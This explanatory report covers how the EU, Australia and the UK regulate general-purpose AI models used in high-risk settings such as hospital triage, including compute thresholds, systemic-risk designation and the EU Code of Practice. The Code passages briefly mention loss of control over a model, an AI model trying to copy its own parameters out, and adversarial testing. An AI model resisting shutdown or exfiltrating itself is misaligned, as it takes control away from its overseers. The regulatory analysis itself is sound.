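# Regulating general-purpose AI models used in high-risk settings: the European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom

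## Why general-purpose models are hard to regulate by use

A general-purpose AI model, which older texts call a foundation model, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can draft a contract and answer a question about chest pain, though OpenAI did not build it specifically for law firms or hospitals. Most earlier AI did one job, such as recognising speech, and had to be redesigned to do another, so lawmakers could regulate it according to that job. The company that trains a general-purpose model may have no dealings with the people who put it to a dangerous use, and lawmakers have to decide which of them to regulate. The European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom have made different choices.

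### Models and systems

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training means feeding it data and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. A trained model on its own is of little use to the public. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, compares the model to an engine. In its example, the ChatGPT app is a system and GPT-4 is the model that drives it.

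The EU's legal definition of a general-purpose model, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, is based on what the model can do, regardless of how the developer sells it. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into other products.

The boundary between a model and a system is not always clear. The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes practical problems to gaps like this, because the Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. Heim and Koessler (2024) had to define the boundary themselves in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They count the parameters and source code as the model and everything else, including the connection through which customers send requests, as the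 system. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, usually contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems, so in the European Commission's reading both sets of rules can apply to them.

### From the developer to the emergency department

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software company buys access and builds a triage assistant. The company writes instructions for weighing symptoms, connects the model to admission forms, adds a screen for nurses and sells the product under its own name. A hospital buys the assistant and uses it to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department.

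In EU terms, the developer is the provider of the model. The software company is a downstream provider, and also the provider of the triage system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds another role, the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further, perhaps on medical text, before anyone builds a product on it. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, the developer could also sell its own triage assistant.

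How much each party can do depends on how the developer supplies the model. Often the model stays on the developer's computers, and the software company sends it text and receives text back through an application programming interface (API). The company cannot inspect the model or change its parameters. If the developer publishes the parameters for download, the software company can retrain the model as it likes, and the developer no longer controls what happens to it. In both cases, the developer knows what data the model was trained on but may never learn that its use involves patients, while the hospital knows its patients and staff but almost nothing about the training.

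### Rules for the tool and rules for the model

Regulation by use places duties on a product like a triage assistant, because ranking patients badly can kill someone, and leaves harmless products alone. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, systems that help judges interpret the law, and safety components in the supply of gas or electricity. Two products could run on the same model and be treated differently. In the Australian department's examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job is high-risk, while software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance records probably is not.

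Suppose, though, that the model in the triage assistant rates chest pain as less urgent when the notes describe a woman, because of patterns in the text it learned from. The software company may catch this in testing. It can reword its instructions, add a fixed rule or change supplier, and the hospital can tell nurses to override the ranking. But neither can search the training data for the cause or retrain a model that runs on someone else's computers. Every other product built on that model will have the same fault, and each maker has to discover it alone. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources justified placing some duties on developers on the ground that deployers may lack the insight or resources to deal with risks that arise in training. The UK government's February 2024 policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, sets out a similar case for binding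 rules on developers. As the law firm DAC Beachcroft summarised it, existing rules handle risks at deployment better than risks that arise while a developer is building the model.

The EU first planned to regulate AI by use alone. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the Commission's original proposal assumed that every AI system had a particular purpose and that one firm would oversee all its parts. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022 while legislators were considering the proposal, undermined both assumptions. Legislators could still have held whoever sold the finished system fully responsible. But system providers objected that they could not answer for faults in a model they had not made, and model developers replied that no risk became real until somebody put their model into a product. Legislators wanted to avoid each side blaming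 the other. They also thought some risks came from the models themselves, whatever the purpose, so they added separate rules for general-purpose models.

Regulating the model puts duties on the developer, the only party that can examine the training data and correct a fault at its source for every product built on the model. It can also take effect before any hospital is involved. But the developer does not know how the model will be used. Whether an error rate is tolerable in triage depends on how crowded the department is, whether a nurse checks each ranking, and what happens to the patient ranked last, so testing the model alone cannot settle the question. Teichmann therefore divides responsibility by what each party can foresee and control: developers can anticipate generic hazards such as disinformation or malicious code, while those who adapt or deploy the model should manage the risks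 of the particular setting.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that asking developers to police their customers would be enough. Many developers already claim to monitor what happens downstream, but even one that keeps its model on its own computers is unlikely to predict every risky modification, and one that fears liability may forbid all modifications, including useful ones. A regulator with powers only over the developer might also be unable to act directly against a software company whose changes had made a model dangerous.

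Using both kinds of rule helps only if companies along the chain share information. The software company cannot assess its triage assistant properly without knowing the model's limits. The European Commission's text of *Recital 101* gives this as the reason for making developers document their models for the companies that build on them.

### High-risk uses and systemic risk

The two kinds of rule address different dangers. "High-risk" describes a use that could harm identifiable people, such as the patient whom the assistant ranks too low. The EU applies the term "systemic risk" to the most advanced general-purpose models, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That harm can spread through the many products built on these models. A model that helped attackers disable hospital networks across a country would pose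 such a risk, even if no hospital had bought it.

The high-risk label applies to a use and the systemic-risk label to a model, so a product can involve both, either or neither. If the triage assistant runs on one of the most advanced models, both apply, because the developer has made a model with systemic risk and the software company has made a high-risk system. If it runs on a much smaller general-purpose model, only the high-risk label applies, though patients are no safer and may be worse off. If one of the most advanced models is used to pre-fill payroll forms, only the systemic-risk label applies, and if a small model is used instead, neither does.

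Australia's 2024 paper drew a similar distinction but called both kinds of AI "high-risk". The first kind was high-risk because of a known or foreseeable use, and the second because it was a highly capable general-purpose model whose uses nobody could foresee. The paper warned that by the time a danger from the second kind became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it.

### What FLOP measures

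A regulator needs some measure of capability to identify the models that pose systemic risk, but capability is hard to measure. The Commission has conceded that it cannot list precisely what a general-purpose model must be able to do. Lawmakers have fallen back on counting the arithmetic operations used in training.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use to represent decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 53,000 of these chips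 a week at their rated speed, or about a thousand of them a year. Training compute rises in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so doubling both quadruples it.

Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but they defend it on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a cloud company can check the figure without learning trade secrets, and a rule based on compute mostly spares small firms because compute costs money.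 Capability tests require a finished model, and user numbers are available only after release. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use high training compute to identify models for closer examination, then decide what precautions to require based on what they find.

Meyers and colleagues are less satisfied with the training-compute threshold. They wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose members Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, so they are not disinterested, but their main technical objection holds regardless. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one to comparable performance. The smaller model may inherit the large one's dangers while its own training compute stays below the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, which a training threshold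 does not count. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules of this type.

There is disagreement about which compute to count. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and developers repeat it often. Yet they also report that improvements made after the main run can be worth five to twenty times the training compute, which makes the count less reliable. EU lawmakers anticipated some of this and called their threshold an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with other indicators of capability. But even an adjusted threshold will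 not measure use. A model's FLOP count is the same in an emergency department as in a payroll office, so a law meant to protect emergency patients still needs a rule about using AI in triage.

### Timeline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and its rules on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice for model providers in July 2025 and proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, on 19 November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties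 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Australian government published a discussion paper in 2023, an interim response in January 2024 and ten proposed guardrails in September 2024. It set the guardrails aside in 2025. It announced mandatory AI Standards in July 2026, with legislation planned for 2027, and duties for frontier developers in November 2026.

The UK government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023 and its consultation response on 6 February 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes response to consultation on a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). On 17 July 2024, a new government announced plans to legislate. In January 2025 it promised a consultation on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Parliament had passed no such law by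 December 2026.

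## Which models the EU treats as posing systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some documentation and copyright duties. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act defines both general-purpose models and those that pose systemic risk by what they can do, but in practice the amount of compute used to train a model usually determines its category.

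### When a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, without a numerical threshold, and excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, and Recital 98 mentions one billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission listed language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

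The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its reference examples were unlike the models the Act should cover. Those examples were small models that academic groups and non-profits had trained for research.

A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, meets the numerical test but does not count as general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

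### The two routes to systemic risk

Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. An unchanged model can therefore have high-impact capabilities at launch and lose that status two years later because other developers have released stronger models. The Commission accepts this and does not read the definition as a fixed level.

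Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act leaves those tools to be specified later. In the meantime, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

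The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the first route the "compute threshold condition". The route works that way in practice, though Article 51 is wider. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, equalled the best models in the world, it would meet the definition of high-impact capabilities and its developer would have the extra duties. But on the Commission's reading, the developer would not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines list only two triggers for notification: crossing the compute threshold, and heavily modifying a model that is already in the category. Other triggers would need a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt without reopening the AI Act.

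It is disputed whether capability alone is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, and calls the separation of that definition from Article 51 confusing. The Commission treats a model as classified once it meets either condition in Article 51. Much of the practical difference is in who bears the burden of proof. On the Commission's reading, a provider that considers its very capable model harmless must use a procedure in Article 52 to show that it is.

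### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute, even after release. The Commission treats any further work a provider does on its own model after the main run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so renaming an updated version does not reset the total.

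The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

A provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and is "strongly advised" to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

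The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument for removing a model from the systemic-risk category. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about making pathogens, the Commission counts that as mitigating a systemic risk, and the model stays in the category. A provider's duties continue after it files its arguments, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

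This procedure gives the moving standard some practical effect. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might have ranked among the strongest in 2023, but its provider could now plausibly show that it is far behind today's strongest models. However, providers have to make that case separately for each model and comply with the full duties in the meantime.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the types of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability,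 and the tools it can use. The recital provides for an overall assessment and gives no criterion a fixed weight. Because "impact" can be enough, a model with moderate capabilities and a very large number of users might qualify.

A provider whose model is designated under these criteria must meet the extra duties from the day the Commission informs it, and can ask for reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must meet the duties from the moment of crossing. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model first met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

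*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that Article 51 allows the Commission to designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, even though its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper points to the model's unusual types of input and output. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its usual test for these requires language, images or video. A protein model would have to qualify through the exception for models that display significant generality. The guidelines list a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems as an example of one that lacks this generality.

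Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The *General FAQ* explains the Commission's power to designate such models but does not name any that the Commission has designated.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognises that companies modify each other's models, but it does not specify when the modifying company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model's generality, capabilities or risks significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. Orrick notes that the rule applies only to downstream companies, not to the original provider.

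Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to cross the threshold takes on duties limited to the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model already poses systemic risk, a version modified past the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of extra duties.

If the developer has not disclosed how much compute the original model took to train and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

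The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule forward-looking. The rule excludes most fine-tuning, as the Commission intends for ordinary businesses, but it also excludes anyone who removes a model's safeguards using little compute. The Commission could in principle still argue that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative.

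Neither the 10^23 figure nor the one-third rule appears to have changed since July 2025. The *General FAQ* gives both, and on 30 July 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described 10^23 as the current threshold. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's publication page for them gives the date as 18 July 2025.

### A worked example

For large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines offer an approximation:

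training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold but about 63 times the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

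| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Yes | No |
| Compute above which a modifier becomes a provider (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The same, if the original compute is unknown (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

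If the software company behind the triage assistant fine-tunes the larger model on a billion tokens of medical text, it uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. To become the provider of a new model, the company would need 5,000 times as much compute, or 5 trillion tokens. With the smaller model it would also need 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the same amount of new data would have the same legal effect whatever the size of the model.

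That equality does not hold under the substitute figures. A company that downloads the smaller model and cannot estimate how much data went into it would become a provider after training it on about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask developers for the original figure.

Parameter counts alone can mislead. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold for a general-purpose model. Another has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

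A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One example in the guidelines uses Nvidia H100 chips, which are rated at 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, training the larger model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks.

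### What the threshold misses

Critics argue that the 10^25 figure misses dangerous models because compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Another criticism is that it catches too many models, because training runs that were exceptional in 2023 have become common.

Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to stay below the threshold. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. They do count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, so distillation keeps a model below the threshold only if it requires a modest amount of generated text. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens to train a model with 8 billion parameters, generating the text would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the training about 5 × 10^22, for a total of less than a tenth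 of the threshold. If the large model generated 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the threshold.

The threshold does not count extra compute used at run time, which can improve a model's answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes, including the EU's, and found that all of them rely on training compute and none attaches a duty to run-time compute. It notes that even the most technically detailed defence of the EU threshold considers only training. The paper considers thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models early but inadequate for governing what happens after training, and it does not conclude that lawmakers should drop them.

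Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defends the threshold on the ground that developers plan large training runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross it. Defenders also rely on designation to catch models the threshold misses, which is how the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the power.

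The argument about timing is strong, but the one about designation is weaker. A provider that notifies the Commission can start its risk assessment before training begins. The Commission can designate a model only after learning enough about it to judge its capabilities or reach, and the duties do not apply to the period before designation. A distilled model might have been on sale for months by then. Designation can fill individual gaps, but if distilled models became the normal way to sell frontier capabilities, the Commission would have to investigate them case by case.

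### How many models are above the line

Outside counts are estimates because developers often do not publish their training compute, and recent counts differ. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026), on the website Tech Jacks Solutions, attributed a count of 12 "notable" models above 10^25 FLOP to an April 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI. A month later, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), on the same site, gave a count of more than 30, also attributed to Epoch AI but taken from another outlet. The first count may be lower partly because it covers only "notable" models. Both figures are too uncertain to show how fast the number is growing.

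Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the months after April.

The threshold may still be right even if it covers a growing number of models. If many companies can build models capable of helping with a serious cyberattack, then many models pose that risk, even if such models are no longer unusual. However, the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that no longer fit the definition, and their providers must either comply or argue that their models do not pose systemic risk.

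### Alternatives to compute, and the prospects for a revision

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published outside research on other ways to classify models. The European Commission (2025) listed six studies in the series. One is about compute thresholds, and another is about identifying new models by changes in their behaviour, an approach that could be an alternative to the one-third rule.

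One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly. It applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few underlying ones, to models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. A regulator could then compare a new model with the most advanced ones on a simple scale. This is closer to the definition in Article 3(64) than a FLOP count is, and a distilled model's low training compute would not lower its score. But the results depend on which benchmarks the regulator picks, and it would have to keep replacing them as models improve.

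General capability is also not a direct measure of danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* therefore proposes two triggers, one based on capability and the other on safety benchmarks for particular risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it says these benchmarks are still in development. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used. It gives the example of bias, which can become a systemic risk through wide use. If a fault in one model distorted triage in thousands of hospitals, the scale of the harm would come from the number of hospitals, which neither training compute nor capability benchmarks measure.

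The Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself, because Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on plans for an update, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, Bertuzzi wrote, the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus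 did not change the figure, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Raising the threshold before developing other criteria would address only the complaint that it catches too many models. A higher threshold would release older models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also give developers more room to build highly capable models below it. At 10^26 FLOP, the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If it were still among the most capable models, the Commission would need another way to find out, and it has postponed work on the criteria that could provide one.

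## What the EU requires of providers of systemic-risk models

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rightsholders have opted out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

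Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters along with information about its architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so a company that releases such a model as open source must still provide the full documentation.

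*Article 55*, as the website RGPD reproduces it, adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce any systemic risks at EU level that could come from the model's development, release or use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the other two duties as tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from cyberattacks and physical intrusion.

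Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is too much, or how quickly a company must report an incident. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of this detail for companies that sign the Code.

### The Code of Practice step by step

The Transparency and Copyright chapters of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. Independent experts wrote the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

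A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter first writes a safety framework, a standing policy for its most advanced models. The framework explains when the company will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also estimates when the company will build a model that reaches the next level of danger. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year.

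For each model, the company identifies the systemic risks. It must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model making it easier to build a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, such as a model enabling large attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

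The company also has to consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. The fault in the earlier triage example, where the model rates women's chest pain as less urgent, would be one of these risks. The Code mentions discrimination as something to consider, but the company could conclude that the bias is not a systemic risk and do nothing more about it under this chapter.

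The company then analyses each risk it has identified. It gathers outside information, such as records of past incidents, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The tests must draw out the model's full abilities. If criminals might misuse the model, for instance, the testers must be at least as good as those criminals at getting results from it. The Code suggests that testing teams will usually need at least 20 business days.

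Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might cover models that help a skilled attacker work faster, and a higher tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge the risk, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

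Possible safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it first to vetted users. The company must also protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, its security must withstand a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must guard against insiders too, including an AI model trying to copy itself out. The security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

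The company sets all this out in a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also contains the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can let the company submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim version. The Code does not require the company to get the AI Office's approval before selling the model. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

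Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, and the company must give them adequate time, information and access, including to versions with few safeguards. The company can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". This can be any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even one never assessed under the Code, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

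### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The deadline for reporting an incident to the AI Office, and where relevant to national authorities, depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
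| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

For all four kinds of harm, the Code also requires a report when the company has good reason to suspect that its model was the cause. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. If the problem continues, the company must provide an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

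If a patient died because the triage assistant ranked them too low, the model's developer would have ten days to report the death after learning of it. The hospital would probably find out first, and might not know which model the assistant ran on. The Code therefore requires developers to tell customers and users how to report incidents, and to check sources such as news reports and incident databases. A developer that did these things badly might learn of the death months later and still meet its deadline, although it would have broken its commitment to monitor.

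### Who signed, and what the others must do

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* described signing as part of the company's plan for complying with the Act, and as a commitment to "continuity, reliability, and trust" as the rules took effect. It also said the Code reinforced safety measures that OpenAI had already pioneered.

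Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which CSET calls the most extensive of the three. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the list gives no reason for the drop from the original 26. All the large developers that Euronews named were still on it.

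Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and has promised to treat those that needed time to implement it as acting in good faith. Under Articles 53 and 55, companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. Companies can use the Code to show compliance only until such standards exist, and the Code itself warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

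A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Meta, which rejected the Code, can therefore choose different safety measures, but it may have to justify them by comparison with the Code.

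The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Models in training and models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. An unreleased model can do harm if somebody steals it, or if the company relies on it to build a more powerful successor that its staff do not fully understand.

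If the company plans to release the model, some duties apply before it does so. Article 55 covers risks from development, and the company may have to notify the Commission before the main training run begins. Signatories also commit to managing risks throughout the model's life, including before release, and to continuing development only while the risks are acceptable. However, the full assessment need only be complete before release, and the model report is due only when the model goes on sale. During training, the AI Office may therefore have the company's notification and safety framework but no test results.

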